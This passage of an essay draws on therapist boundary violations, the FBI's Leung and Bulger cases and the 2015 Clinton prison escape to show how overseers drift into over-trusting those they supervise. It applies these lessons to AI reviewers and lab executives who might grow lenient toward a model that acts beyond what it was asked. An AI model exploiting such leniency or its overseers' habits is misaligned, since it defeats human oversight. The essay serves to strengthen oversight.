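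The therapist could easily have enjoyed her patient's sympathy, never raised the subject, and given him news of her mother every week. He would then have been looking after her, and she would have found it harder to challenge him about anything. She might also have stopped mentioning him to colleagues.

*This Couldn't Happen to Me* (Norris, Gutheil and Strasburger, 2003) describes a psychiatrist who treated a woman for ten years. During that time, he arranged to sell her two of his boats, which she had not seen. He bought her silver service for $200, although an appraiser had valued it at $1,600, and accepted a refrigerator and a dining table as gifts. She sold him her father's coin collection to pay for launching one of the boats. Within a year, the bank had repossessed the boat and she had declared bankruptcy.

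### How a therapist's judgment goes wrong

Countertransference can make an exception to the usual rules look like good treatment. *Analysts Who Commit Sexual Boundary Violations* (Celenza and Gabbard, 2003) describes a common pattern. The patient is suicidal, and nothing the therapist tries seems to help. He gets angry with her but cannot bear to think he hates a patient, so he covers the anger by being especially loving. He then decides that only extraordinary methods will reach her.

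Once a therapist has lost professional distance, he can justify nearly anything. Psychiatric Times' *Prevention of Boundary Violations* gives the typical excuse that the patient never had loving parents, so the therapist has to love her better than they did. He can use this to argue for free treatment, extra visits and hugs. He may reason carefully, but he starts from what he wants to do.

Celenza and Gabbard worked out these motives afterwards, from therapists they had evaluated or treated, and the psychoanalytic parts are difficult to test. They also observed that an offending analyst's other patients commonly reported acceptable work during the same period. This observation doesn't depend on the theory, and it suggests that checking a random sample of his cases might have found nothing wrong. Similarly, Nadia, the hypothetical AI reviewer, would still have blocked another company's model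 for the same log.

Norris and her co-authors list the circumstances in which therapists lose professional distance. These often include life crises such as a bad marriage, illness or disappointment at work, especially in midlife and late in a career. Even a promotion can unsettle someone. A lonely therapist may start confiding in a patient, who then takes care of him. Life crises such as separation and bereavement were also common in the American personnel files on prison staff.

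Another danger is seeing a patient as special, perhaps because she is talented, famous or unusually difficult to treat. The therapist gives her longer sessions or lets her unpaid bill grow. Therapists who ask for advice about such a patient often begin, "I don't usually do this with my patients, but in this case…" Some therapists also cannot say no to a patient because they cannot bear her distress or rage.

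Senior therapists are prone to the belief in the paper's title, that it couldn't happen to me, because other people come to them for advice and they trust their own control. One refused to have a consultant review his relationship with a patient because he knew the consultant would tell him to end it.

These risk factors come from consultations on cases that had gone wrong, with support from other clinicians' writing. Like the prison files, this evidence includes no comparison with colleagues who had the same troubles but behaved properly.

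### How many therapists offend

Most surveys ask about sex, which is easier to define than a loss of professional distance. *Psychiatrist-patient sexual contact* (Gartrell et al., 1986) reports a national survey of American psychiatrists in which 7.1% of 1,057 men and 3.1% of 257 women acknowledged sexual contact with their patients. Offenders may have been less willing to reply, or may have lied, so the true rate could well have been higher.

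Very few of the offenders can have been unaware of the rule. In the second report on the survey (1987), 98% of respondents said that sex between therapist and patient is always inappropriate. But 74% of the 84 offenders thought it could be appropriate after therapy had ended, compared with about 30% of all respondents. Many of the offenders had apparently used this exception to excuse their own conduct.

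British psychologists' self-reports gave figures similar to the American ones, according to *Boundary violation and sexual exploitation in psychiatry and psychotherapy* (2004). Trainees report a lower rate. In *Psychiatric residents' sexual contact with educators and patients*, 0.9% of 548 American psychiatric residents said they had been sexually involved with patients. But they had been treating patients for only a few years, so the lower rate doesn't show that they were more careful than more experienced therapists.

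*Psychotherapists' attitudes to intimate and informal behaviour towards clients* (Vesentini, Van Overmeire and colleagues, 2020) reports the most recent large survey of therapists, conducted in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The researchers received 786 questionnaires, a response rate of 39.8%. *Counselling and intimate relationships with clients*, from the Australian training provider AIPC, summarises the group's later results. Over 70% of therapists had been attracted to a client, 27% had fantasised about sexual contact, and about 3% had had a sexual relationship, usually with only one client.

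Surveying patients avoids relying on offenders to confess. In *#patientstoo*, Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 2,503 people in Germany, with a response rate of 44.1%. Thirty-eight reported sexual contact with a health professional who was treating them. Of the 36 who named the profession, seven said psychotherapist. Clemens and colleagues note that only 7% to 10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy, which would be about 175 to 250 people in the sample. Seven cases would then be roughly 3% to 4% of therapy patients, which is a high rate but based on very few cases.

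In a column for the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, the psychologist Christine Courtois writes that sexual violations may occur in about 10% of professional relationships. This can hardly mean one relationship in ten, because most offenders offend with only one of their many patients.

A few percent seems the most reasonable estimate of how many therapists have sexual contact with a patient over a career. The drop from 7.1% of American men in 1986 to 3% of Flemish therapists isn't evidence of progress, because the countries, professions and questions differ. Disciplinary records don't settle the rate either. *Psychiatrists Disciplined by a State Medical Board* found that psychiatrists made up 12.8% of 584 disciplined doctors in California, nearly twice their share of a comparison group, and that they were more likely than other doctors to be disciplined over sexual relationships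 with patients. But *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada* notes that patients of different specialists may differ in how readily they complain.

### Single and repeat offenders

Most therapists known to have had sex with patients did so with only one. Celenza had treated, supervised, evaluated or advised 48 such therapists, and 36 of them had been involved with a single patient, typically in a long relationship that both people saw as a romance. Gabbard had seen more than 150 offenders, including some pastoral counsellors, and judged fewer than a quarter to be predators. Gartrell's survey, which did not depend on who came for treatment, found that 66% of offenders had been involved with only one patient.

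Celenza and Gabbard accept that people sent for evaluation are a skewed sample, since many predators deny everything and refuse to be evaluated. A therapist with one known victim may have others who are unknown. Repeat offenders can also do most of the harm even if they are a minority. If Celenza's 36 single offenders had one victim each and the 12 repeat offenders had five each, the repeat offenders would account for 60 of the 96 victims.

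Employers can try to screen out predatory therapists before hiring them, although letters of recommendation are rarely useful for this, according to Psychiatric Times. But screening, like vetting in prisons, can't catch someone who changes only after being hired.

### Testing the slippery slope

Clinicians built the theory by tracing back cases that ended in sex, and they nearly always found smaller exceptions along the way. The psychiatrist Jerome Kroll accepts this in *Boundary Violations* (2001), but asks how many therapists make the same small exceptions and never exploit anyone.

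Here are some invented figures for 1,000 therapists:

| | Serious violation | No serious violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made small exceptions | 19 | 701 | 720 |
| Made none | 1 | 279 | 280 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 720 therapists who made small exceptions, 19 (2.6%) went on to a serious violation. Those 19 make up 95% of the 20 serious cases, so small exceptions look very dangerous to someone who studies only those cases. Nobody can calculate the 2.6% from the serious cases alone, because it also depends on the other 701 therapists who made small exceptions, whom the investigators never met.

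Small exceptions still help predict offending in this example. Therapists who made none had a rate of 0.4%, and those who made some were about seven times as likely to offend. But if 931 of the 980 harmless therapists had made small exceptions, the rate would have been about 2% in both groups, and the exceptions would not have helped predict offending, even though the 20 cases would look exactly the same.

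Schoener (1998), a psychologist who has consulted on more than 3,000 cases of sexual misconduct, says that self-disclosure is by far the most common violation to precede sex with a client. Kroll cites a survey in which almost 70% of psychologists used self-disclosure at least sometimes. If 7% of therapists have sex with clients, and all of them self-disclose first, then about 10% of therapists who self-disclose are offenders. If 3% offend, the figure is about 4%.

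Schoener also reports a more direct test, from a 1988 dissertation by Borys. Borys compared therapists who admitted sex with clients to those who did not, using a scale of social habits such as eating out with a client or inviting one to a party. The scale correctly classified 55% of the 44 offenders and 79.4% of the others. In a group of 1,000 therapists with 30 offenders, it would flag about 16 offenders and about 200 non-offenders. The scale should have been more accurate, because one item was becoming friends with a client after therapy ended, and 40 of the 44 offenders had had a sexual relationship with a client after that point.

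Vesentini and colleagues classed about a fifth of the therapists they surveyed as "rather sexually permissive". These therapists were more often attracted to clients and fantasised more about romance, but they did not start sexual relationships with clients more often. The last finding is fairly weak evidence, since a rate of 3% would mean only about 24 offenders in the whole survey.

These studies are evidence against using a therapist's general style as a warning sign. They don't test the more plausible version of the theory, in which a therapist who is formal with everyone else starts making growing exceptions for one patient. Schoener lists this kind of change among the things supervisors should watch for. To test this version, researchers would need to follow ordinary therapists over time and record how they treat each patient. Likewise, a reviewer of AI systems who is relaxed with every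 model might be less worrying than a strict reviewer who has become relaxed with a particular model.

### When the theory becomes a rulebook

By 1998, Gutheil and Gabbard thought their own theory had helped cause an overreaction. They describe a hearing before a licensing board in the American Midwest. A patient had asked a psychiatrist for the names of noncoercive local churches, and the psychiatrist gave him a list that included his own. An expert witness testified that this fell below the minimum standard of care because the patient might choose that church, the two might sit together, and their families might become involved. The testimony did not establish that the patient had been exploited.

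In another case, a doctor phoned a patient at home because she had sobbed in his office over several deaths in her family. She said she was all right and later reported him for calling. Gutheil and Gabbard concluded that boards should judge each case in its context and treat boundaries as flexible standards of good practice rather than lists of forbidden acts.

Kroll goes further, arguing that much of what the theory calls a crossing is a technique that other schools of therapy use on purpose, and that rules about fees or self-disclosure reflect the fashions and legal worries of the time. He also thinks coldness does harm. One trainee analyst stayed so neutral that he never asked about a patient's seriously ill baby. At the next session, the patient told him he was sicker than she was, and quit.

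Norris and her co-authors describe such criticism as a backlash by a few scholars and say that most practitioners still consider boundaries essential. Kroll does not dispute that sex with patients is wrong or that boundaries matter. His objection to the backward reasoning is correct, and the theory's supporters need better data to answer it.

The drawback of judging each exception in context is that the therapist knows the context best, and her judgment may have gone wrong. Gutheil and Brodsky's advice on the blizzard partly addresses this problem. The therapist may give the lift, but she should behave as she would in the office, write it down, discuss it at the next session and mention it in supervision. If she notices she doesn't want to write it down, she should consult somebody. This lets her use her judgment while giving another person the chance to disagree with it.

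### Supervision, consultation and checklists

In clinical supervision, a therapist regularly discusses cases with another clinician, usually a more senior one. Supervision should catch problems that the therapist can't see, but the supervisor has to know what to do about them. Norris and her co-authors describe a patient who developed erotic feelings for his therapist. The therapist didn't know how to respond, and neither did two layers of senior supervisors, who recommended ending the therapy. The baffled patient then hung around the clinic trying to find out what had happened, and the staff took him for a stalker.

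Therapists can seek consultation, or advice from a colleague, about a difficult case, but those who need it most have the strongest reasons to avoid it. In Gartrell's survey, 41% of the psychiatrists who had been sexually involved with patients sought consultation because of it, but too late to prevent the involvement.

A therapist can also corrupt the process by choosing a friend who will approve or by leaving things out. Psychiatric Times mentions one who was regularly having sex with a patient and told his consultant only about "struggles with countertransference". In the rehabilitation plans that Celenza and Gabbard describe for offenders, a coordinator or oversight body names two or three suitable supervisors for the offender to choose from. The supervisors have also read an independent assessment of the case, so they don't depend entirely on the offender's own account.

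Many therapists have therapy themselves, partly to learn about their own weaknesses. Kroll says that surveys have consistently found higher rates of sexual offences among therapists who had undergone personal therapy, and among those who were better trained. Troubled therapists may be more likely to seek therapy, so this doesn't mean that therapy makes them offend. But it gives no support to the idea that therapists' own therapy protects their patients.

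Teaching may help trainees with feelings they don't know how to handle. In *Intimate and sexual feelings in psychotherapy* (2023), most of the Flemish therapists said their education had hardly covered intimate and sexual feelings towards clients. More lectures on the rule would probably help less, because nearly every psychiatrist in Gartrell's survey already agreed with it.

The psychiatrists Epstein and Simon developed the Exploitation Index, a list of questions that therapists ask themselves about their current behaviour with patients. It is cheap and private, and it could alert an honest therapist to a habit she hadn't noticed. Gutheil and Gabbard think it may be useful for some clinicians, but they point out that normal practice varies a lot between therapists, and even between one therapist's patients. The Index also relies on the user's honesty, and a therapist who believes his patient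 is a special case can explain away every high score.

The evidence for these safeguards is mostly clinicians' experience. Psychiatric Times recommends education, consultation and personal therapy, but says that none is foolproof and cites no trial in which any of them reduced violations. Celenza and Gabbard are convinced that rehabilitation often works, but they admit that a sceptic could reasonably disagree, because the only independent measures are later complaints and lost licences, and a former offender might be hiding new violations.

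As in prisons, serious cases are so rare that a trial would be difficult. If 3% of therapists offend at some point in a 30-year career, about one in 1,000 would offend for the first time each year. Researchers could instead count smaller exceptions, which are much more common, but Borys's results suggest that many of these would be unrelated to serious violations.

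## Official inquiries into FBI handlers and a prison escape

After a disaster, a government may appoint investigators who can read confidential files and question the managers as well as the person who went wrong. Prison researchers and clinicians rarely get such access. An inquiry usually covers only one case, but it can trace it over many years and compare what people remember with what they wrote at the time.

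One of the fullest inquiries concerns James J. Smith, an FBI agent in Los Angeles, and Katrina Leung, his source on China for 18 years. The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General went through more than 300,000 pages and held more than 100 interviews, including long ones with Smith, for its report *A Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006). The FBI classified the 236-page report as secret, but a 23-page summary is public.

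### How Smith came to run Leung

Leung first came to the FBI's attention as a suspect. In 1980 she moved to Los Angeles, into an apartment building the FBI called a "nest of spies", and managed a company the FBI suspected of illegally passing American technology to China. The FBI opened a full investigation of her in February 1981. By August it knew that she was close to a pro-China activist who was a main subject of another investigation. An inexperienced agent closed Leung's case that November without interviewing her. The agent thought she wasn't allowed to interview somebody under investigation, reasoning that the inspector general called incomprehensible.

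Smith had been an agent for 12 years, five of them working on China, when he reopened the case in August 1982, hoping that Leung could tell him about the activist. Leung talked freely. Smith ran the required background checks, and in December the FBI took her on as a source. The inspector general found nothing wrong with this vetting. In August 1983, less than a year after their first interview, Smith and Leung began a sexual relationship.

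Smith later told investigators he was confident Leung wouldn't reveal the affair or blackmail him, since she had as much to lose as he did. He may have been right, as the summary describes no threat from her. But any close look at Leung could now expose Smith too, so he had a reason to protect her whether or not she asked him to. Tom, the hypothetical prison officer, was free to refuse Reed until Reed threatened him, while Smith's freedom to refuse Leung was similarly limited from the first night of the affair, without any threat.

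In 1984 Leung became an American citizen, after Smith helped speed up the process, and started work as a double agent. The FBI wanted Chinese intelligence to recruit her, so it encouraged her to flaunt her FBI contacts. The plan worked, but it also meant that later reports of her dealings with Chinese intelligence had an innocent explanation, because she was supposed to be dealing with them.

The FBI had good reasons to value Leung in the 1980s. She passed polygraph tests in 1984 and 1986. A Chinese defector confirmed much of what she had reported, and the CIA gave positive feedback. Shortly after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, she travelled to China and reported on conditions inside the government, when almost no such information was getting out.

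Most of this was evidence that Leung told the FBI the truth about China, and much weaker evidence about what she told China about the FBI. When Nadia, the hypothetical AI reviewer, traced 400 quoted approvals, she tested the same thing she later trusted. The FBI tested what Leung reported about China, but came to trust her in her dealings with China as well. An AI lab could make the same mistake with a model that writes excellent code, since the quality of the code is little evidence of whether the model also does things nobody asked for.

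### The agent who investigated another agent's affair

In 1984 Smith became the lead agent in the espionage investigation of Richard Miller, a former FBI agent. The FBI suspected Miller of passing secrets to Svetlana Ogorodnikova, a Soviet agent with whom he was having an affair. Smith continued his own affair throughout the investigation. He told the inspector general that he had seen the Miller case as merely a "cautionary tale".

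During that investigation, as Smith was about to meet Leung, his supervisor casually asked whether he was in a Miller-Svetlana situation himself. Smith said no. The supervisor believed him and later said he had never really suspected anything.

Smith continued his affair with a source even after spending months building a case against a man who had done the same. It is hard to imagine better training on the dangers. Similarly, nearly all the psychiatrists in Gartrell's survey knew the rule against sex with patients, but some still broke it. Smith's behaviour doesn't prove that such training is useless, because he had already started the affair, and a warning might do more for someone who hasn't.

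Leung also had a sporadic affair in the late 1980s with William Cleveland, a supervisor in the FBI's San Francisco office. Smith, who had introduced them, didn't know about the affair. Colleagues described Cleveland as very religious and a mainstay of the China programme. He maintained that he never discussed FBI business with Leung when they were alone, and in 2002 he passed a polygraph in which he denied giving sensitive information to any foreign intelligence service.

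If Cleveland's account is true, two agents had affairs with the same woman and only one told her secrets, so a handler's attachment to a source doesn't determine what he will do for her. But Cleveland hid the relationship from the FBI, which left his colleagues without a fact they badly needed when deciding whether to trust her.

### The warnings of 1990 and 1991

In June 1990 the FBI received information that Leung had told Chinese officials about a secret technical operation that was still running. She had also revealed parts of a highly classified counterintelligence programme. The headquarters official in charge of both asked Smith about it. Smith answered that Leung couldn't have given away the programme, because he hadn't known about it himself. The official accepted this and didn't ask about the technical operation.

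Smith's answer should have raised the question of whether he was the source of the leak about the technical operation. He assumed that Leung could know an FBI secret only if he knew it first, which would make him the obvious suspect.

Ten months later, in April 1991, the FBI learned that Leung was using an alias to talk to her Chinese handler and had given him details of current FBI operations and investigations. At a headquarters meeting, an analyst advised keeping her because he thought the FBI was gaining far more from her than it was giving away. Nobody had told him about the 1990 leak or the full extent of the new one. Others thought Smith needed to control her more firmly, and the managers left the problem to him. No one asked how Leung had got the information. Smith later conceded that anything she supplied to China had come from him.

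According to notes Smith made at the time, he confronted Leung. She said that the Chinese had discovered her relationship with the FBI in 1990 and coerced her into cooperating, and that she had to give them information to get any from them. Smith told her to take a polygraph test, and she refused. He reported none of this. He told the FBI that the matter had been resolved, and his managers took his word for it. He was more careful with her for three or four months, then went back to dealing with her as he had before.

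Smith told the inspector general that he kept Leung on because he believed she was too important to lose and that he could win back her loyalty. He admitted that he was also afraid an inquiry would uncover the affair and end his career. An honest handler might have shared the first belief, as the analyst did on the facts he had, but would have had no reason to hide Leung's admission and refusal from headquarters. Smith presumably expected that others who saw the same evidence would drop her or at least investigate.

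The FBI also kept poor records of both incidents. Staff labelled the messages about the 1990 leak inconsistently, so they ended up in different files, with almost nothing in Leung's own. The headquarters officials responsible for her knew about both leaks but didn't connect them. Anyone who later took over her case and read her file would have seen a productive source with very little against her.

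### The airport, the liar and the softened order

In March 1992 Smith went to London for work and then took five days' leave to tour the United Kingdom. Leung flew out to join him. His supervisor, who had moved to Los Angeles only a few months earlier, went to the airport to surprise him when he got back and saw Leung, whom she knew, there.

She told nobody at the FBI. When investigators interviewed her years later, she first said she had seen Smith and Leung together in the customs area, then said she had gone to the airport twice and seen them on different days. Customs records show that the two were on the same flight and entered customs at the same time. Smith said his supervisor drove him home and never mentioned Leung. The inspector general concluded that she depended on Smith too much and was reluctant to confront him.

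Another source gave the FBI a more direct warning that year, reporting that China had a double agent "working in the FBI", a woman named Katrina. An inexperienced agent in Los Angeles left the name out of the message to headquarters, which then sent Smith and an analyst to question the source. Smith acknowledged that the accusation was about Leung, but he called the person who made it a liar and a misogynist, and argued that the story fitted the public relationship the FBI had approved. The officials at headquarters were new to the China programme and thought highly of Smith, so they dropped the matter.

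Smith acted much as Nadia did with the forged approval. He had the evidence and interpreted it charitably. He also had to find a reason to dismiss the person it came from, which is easy with informants because many of them lie.

Smith kept describing Leung to headquarters as "reliable" and "stable". In the evaluations he wrote every six months, he led his supervisors to believe that she had recently taken a polygraph test, although her last had been in 1986. In about 1995 a supervisor at headquarters began to suspect that the Chinese had turned her against the United States. He wrote this in a note attached only to the headquarters copy of a document, and nobody responded. He didn't raise it with Smith or the Los Angeles office.

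He did ask an analyst to review her file in depth, and the analyst found that she hadn't taken a polygraph test in ten years. The analyst drafted a message ordering Los Angeles to test her within six months. By then the supervisor had been moved to another post. His successor believed headquarters couldn't compel a field office to do anything the rules didn't specifically require. He therefore changed the order to a suggestion that Los Angeles consider a test, and Smith ignored it.

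FBI rules required two agents to witness any payment to a source, but in April 1990, two months before the first serious warning, headquarters allowed Smith to pay Leung without a witness. He never renewed the exemption, and nobody noticed until 1999, when his boss told him to apply again. The FBI granted him another blanket exemption without asking why he needed it. Other agents occasionally witnessed payments, but he was usually alone with her. Over the 18 years, the FBI paid Leung more than $1.7 million for her services and expenses.

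### Smith's last years at the FBI, and the prosecutions

The FBI promoted Smith to supervisor of the Los Angeles China squad in October 1996, and he kept Leung as his source, which was unusual for a supervisor. He treated her like a member of the squad and consulted her about its operations. His new boss had no experience in Chinese counterintelligence and let Smith approve his own messages to headquarters about her.

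In October 1998 the Los Angeles office opened an espionage investigation into an employee of a defence contractor. Smith supervised it and told Leung all about it. In spring 2000 the informant behind the investigation reported that Leung was a Chinese agent with a source inside the FBI. A senior official at headquarters, who had once been Smith's boss, immediately told Smith. A few months later the same informant reported that Leung was "in bed with" the Los Angeles office, and someone told Smith that too. The senior official later said that he hadn't suspected Smith and hadn't been sure whether the informant meant "in bed with" literally.

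In August 2000 the head of counterintelligence decided the allegations didn't justify an investigation, calling them a case of "sources pointing fingers at each other". The informant had accused Leung, but Leung had made no such accusation against the informant. Smith's superiors in Los Angeles had suggested giving him a polygraph test. Headquarters officials decided against it because they didn't want to alert him, even though he already knew about both reports. He retired that November, after which the FBI couldn't compel him to take the test.

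The investigation of Leung finally began in May 2001. That August, the investigating team reported that an espionage relationship between her and an FBI employee was "unlikely". Its members had all passed polygraph tests before starting, so they probably had nothing to hide. They changed their view only after they got permission in December to use special investigative techniques and soon found that Smith and Leung were more than friends.

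Police arrested both of them in April 2003. Prosecutors charged Smith with gross negligence in handling national defence documents. He agreed to cooperate and pleaded guilty instead to making false statements, for hiding the relationship during a routine security interview. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $10,000 fine.

No court convicted Leung of espionage. Prosecutors charged her with copying national defence information with intent to injure the United States or benefit a foreign country. In January 2005 a judge dismissed the case for prosecutorial misconduct, because Smith's plea agreement barred him from sharing further information with Leung or her lawyers. While the government was appealing, she pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI and filing a false tax return. She received three years' probation, 100 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine. The inspector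 general found that she had passed classified information to China without permission, but nobody has tested that finding in a criminal trial.

### How Smith's managers came to share his view

Most of Smith's managers hardly knew Leung, so she can't have won them over in person. But they trusted Smith, who had taken her side, and they decided in her favour more often than the evidence warranted.

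This could happen easily because Smith stayed while his managers moved on. Between 1990 and 1996, the China squad in Los Angeles had three supervisors, and four people at headquarters had direct responsibility for Leung. None of the managers had time to read everything she had reported. By the mid-1990s, Smith was the only person at the FBI who fully understood the case, so each new manager had to learn about it from him. Rotating managers can therefore increase the power of a handler who stays. Research on auditors and inspectors offers some evidence on whether it works to rotate the handlers instead.

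Smith's managers had reason to defer to him on China. He was an expert with an excellent record, and a newcomer who overruled him on a Chinese official's career or the meaning of a speech would usually have been wrong. But they also deferred to him on whether his own source was loyal and how she had learned his squad's secrets. His expertise was of little use on those questions, and he had strong reasons to give the wrong answers.

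The managers also described the China programme as understaffed and overworked. A 1995 headquarters report praised the FBI's decentralised approach, under which managers were told not to interfere in field operations and to approve the field's requests unless they had a specific reason to refuse. Under those conditions, some of the warnings might have been neglected whichever agent was involved. Still, the inspector general found that Smith's reputation in 1991 had put him beyond criticism, and that his managers left the concerns about Leung to him because they trusted him too much. They probably wouldn't have trusted an ordinary agent with an ordinary source as much.

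The FBI also had something to lose by doubting Leung. As she became more prominent in the Chinese community, Smith's standing as an expert grew too. If she was working for China, someone would have to recheck years of reports that other agencies had already received.

AI labs should take this seriously because the executives who approve a model may rarely oversee it directly. At Anthropic, they base the formal decision on a written report. If the staff who know the model best have become too lenient toward it, executives who never talk to it could become too lenient as well. This risk would be greater if the executives changed jobs every year or two while everybody kept asking the same researcher about the model.

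### The recommendations and what became of them

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General made 11 recommendations in 2006. Its October 2013 report, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*, counted five as fully implemented and six as "resolved, but not closed", meaning the FBI still had work to do on them.

| Type | Recommendation | Status in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
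| Checks on the source | Keep up headquarters reviews of sources, with enough staff | Not closed |
| Checks on the source | Repeat background investigations of long-term sources | Closed |
| Records | Keep red flags and other concerns in one part of the source's file | Not closed |
| Records | Make supervisors confirm that they have read these and say what they did | Not closed |
| Records | Record every document passed, every topic discussed and who was there | Not closed |
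| Records | Keep records of file reviews indefinitely | Closed |
| Contact | Have a second agent meet the source regularly with the handler | Not closed |
| Contact | Limit the years an agent can handle one source | Not closed |
| Rules for agents | Carry out counterintelligence polygraph tests | Closed |
| Rules for agents | Provide ethics training every year | Closed |
| Rules for agents | Ban blanket exemptions from the handling rules | Closed |

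By 2013 the FBI hadn't finished carrying out either of the two recommendations about contact. It had made a second agent's attendance routine for most sources but not for one category, which the public summary doesn't identify. It had also reversed its policy on time limits. In September 2006 the FBI said that an agent could handle a source for only a set number of years unless a senior manager approved a written justification for more, but in February 2010 it said that there was no limit. The inspector general didn't insist on a strict limit and offered to close the recommendation if the FBI went back to its earlier policy.

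The FBI may have had a reasonable case for dropping the limit. A source who has risked her life for years trusting one agent may not want to start again with a stranger. But written justifications would have allowed for such cases, and would have required someone other than the handler to consider every few years whether the handler should keep the source.

The inspector general argued, plausibly, that a second agent who met Smith and Leung regularly would probably have questioned their relationship. But a second agent helps only if he stays independent of both the source and the first agent. The supervisor at the airport saw Smith and Leung together and said nothing, and Cleveland, who also knew Leung well, was having an affair with her himself.

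Overall, the inspector general thought the FBI had made excellent progress on its policies. The reviewers did not examine individual source files to see whether agents followed those policies. FBI officials expected to finish updating the remaining policies by the end of 2013.

The Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026) lists the same six recommendations as still unfinished at the end of 2025, 12 years later. It dates the decision to put all six on hold to April 2013, six months before the follow-up review that discussed them in detail. The FBI believes it has sent enough documents to close them, but the inspector general hasn't agreed and says the office would have to research the issue after so long. It's therefore unclear whether the FBI now limits how long an agent can handle a source. The recommendation on that point may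 be open because the FBI never acted, or because nobody has checked.

A 2019 audit by the inspector general suggests that the wider problem persisted. According to The Federalist, a conservative outlet, the auditors found that the FBI lacked proper processes for overseeing long-term sources and had kept using some it should have dropped. Its vetting didn't comply with Justice Department rules, and the auditors made 16 recommendations. Vetting matters more when there is no limit on how long a handler can work with a source, because it may be the only time someone else takes a fresh look at that source.

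### John Connolly and James "Whitey" Bulger

A handler can also be won over without romance. John Connolly, an FBI agent in Boston, recruited the gangster James "Whitey" Bulger as an informant in 1975. They had grown up in the same South Boston housing project. Bulger informed on the Italian Mafia, which was the FBI's main target in the city and his competitor, so the arrests helped both Connolly's career and Bulger's business.

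Connolly protected Bulger. In 2002 a federal jury convicted Connolly of racketeering, obstruction of justice and lying to the FBI. He had tipped Bulger off about a coming indictment, and Bulger fled and stayed free until 2011. In 2008 a Florida jury convicted Connolly of second-degree murder for the 1982 killing of John Callahan, a businessman. Prosecutors said he had warned Bulger's gang that Callahan might talk to investigators.

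Connolly's supervisor, John Morris, admitted taking $7,000 from Bulger and his partner Stephen Flemmi. Smith's supervisors were too trusting, but Morris had taken bribes, so he would have been in trouble himself if anyone had looked closely at Bulger. Having a manager in that position is worse than having none, because everyone above him assumes someone is checking.

It's difficult to say how much of Connolly's loyalty came from handling Bulger, because he had admired Bulger since boyhood, and gifts and ambition also played a part. The case is better evidence that a handler can come to treat a source's interests as his own than of how quickly ordinary contact would cause this.

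### How favours grew at Clinton prison

In June 2015 two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, cut their way out of the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. During a three-week search, police shot Matt dead and captured Sweat. Overtime alone cost the state $22.8 million, according to the Associated Press' *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*. A year later, Catherine Leahy Scott, the state's inspector general, published a 150-page report on the escape.

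Joyce Mitchell, a civilian, supervised the tailor shop where both men worked. Shapiro (2017), in *2 years ago, a pair of killers made a prison break*, quotes Scott's finding that Mitchell had formed "personal relationships with both inmates" as early as mid-2014. Over the next several months she did what Scott called "improper favors" for them, such as sharing food, phoning Matt's daughter for him and smuggling in personal items. She sent Sweat notes saying she loved him and had sexual encounters with Matt in the shop.

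Mitchell then bought six hacksaw blades and gave them to Matt, and smuggled in more tools inside frozen hamburger meat. In 2015 she agreed to drive the getaway car and run away with the two men, but she didn't turn up on the night of the escape. She pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to at least two years and four months and at most seven years in prison.

Gene Palmer had been an officer for 27 years and described himself as a "go-to guy" for prisoners. He liked the two men's art. Matt gave him at least ten paintings and three drawings, most of them of Palmer's family, which broke the prison's rules on gifts. KREM's *5 ways inmates escaped 'Little Siberia' prison* lists what Palmer did in return. He started with art supplies, then walked Matt to his cell by a route that avoided the metal detectors. He also let the men onto the catwalks behind their cells, warned Matt about possible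 cell searches, got the two men neighbouring cells and finally delivered Mitchell's frozen meat.

Palmer's lawyer said Palmer had no idea he was helping an escape. Scott answered that even if Palmer didn't know what was inside the meat, he knew the meat itself was contraband. Palmer pleaded guilty over the meat and the pliers and screwdriver he had brought in, and the judge gave him six months in jail. After the escape, he had burned some of the paintings and hidden others in the woods near his home.

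Mitchell was attached to the prisoners and had planned to leave with them. Palmer seems to have had no such plans, but he had decided that the two men were all right, and after that he didn't think the rules about metal detectors and gifts applied to them. A person who reviews an AI is much more likely to resemble Palmer than Mitchell. Palmer's 27 years in the job suggest that experienced officers are at risk too.

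The order of events only loosely fits the sequence of selection, setup and play in prison training manuals. According to KREM, Matt and Sweat began planning the escape in January 2015. Mitchell had been doing them favours for about six months by then, so the early favours were probably not part of the plan. But Sweat said that he and Matt sold art to staff very cheaply because one day they might be "in a bind" and need help, so they were building up goodwill before they had a specific use for it. A supervisor who had looked for a plot in autumn 2014 might have found only venison, biscuits and a phone call to a prisoner's daughter.

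### The checks that lapsed

Clinton's rules should have stopped the escape no matter how fond of the prisoners Mitchell and Palmer had become. Staff at the front gate were supposed to search employees' bags, but they didn't, so Mitchell was able to bring in the blades. Palmer was supposed to search prisoners returning from the tailor shop. He admitted that he usually didn't, and he didn't make them go through the metal detector either.

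A computer produced a random list of cells to search each day, but staff chose which cell on the list to search. Nobody searched Sweat's cell in the year before the escape. An officer searched Matt's cell on 21 March 2015 and missed a hole about 18 by 14 inches in the back wall, although the cell covered only about 48 square feet.

Sweat spent 85 nights outside his cell working on the escape route. Guards should have made more than 400 checks during that time, according to WTSP, and Scott found that any one of them, done properly, would have exposed him. If guards had done even one check in 100 properly, at random, Sweat would have had only about a 2% chance of getting past all 400, so they must have skipped proper checks almost every time.

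Sweat didn't rely entirely on luck. He told investigators that he stayed in his cell on the few nights when he didn't know the guards on duty. He could rely on the habits of the guards he knew whether or not they liked him, but he didn't want to find out how a stranger would behave. This is some of the most direct evidence in any of these cases that a supervised party can make use of its familiarity with its overseers.

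Managers also had warnings about Mitchell. Scott reported that civilian supervisors and security staff knew she often gave prisoners food but did not intervene. The supervisor who put her in charge of the tailor shop testified that "staff shortages and production pressures" had left her no choice. Mitchell's favours may not have stood out much. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized Employees Charged Following High Profile Escape* reports that the investigation after the escape exposed widespread smuggling by guards and other staff.

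Clinton prison and the FBI both let mandatory checks become optional. At Clinton, officers made their own selections from a list that was meant to prevent them from doing so. At the FBI, an official rewrote an order for a polygraph test as a suggestion. Each change left the decision to people who had grown used to the people being supervised, or who trusted someone who had.

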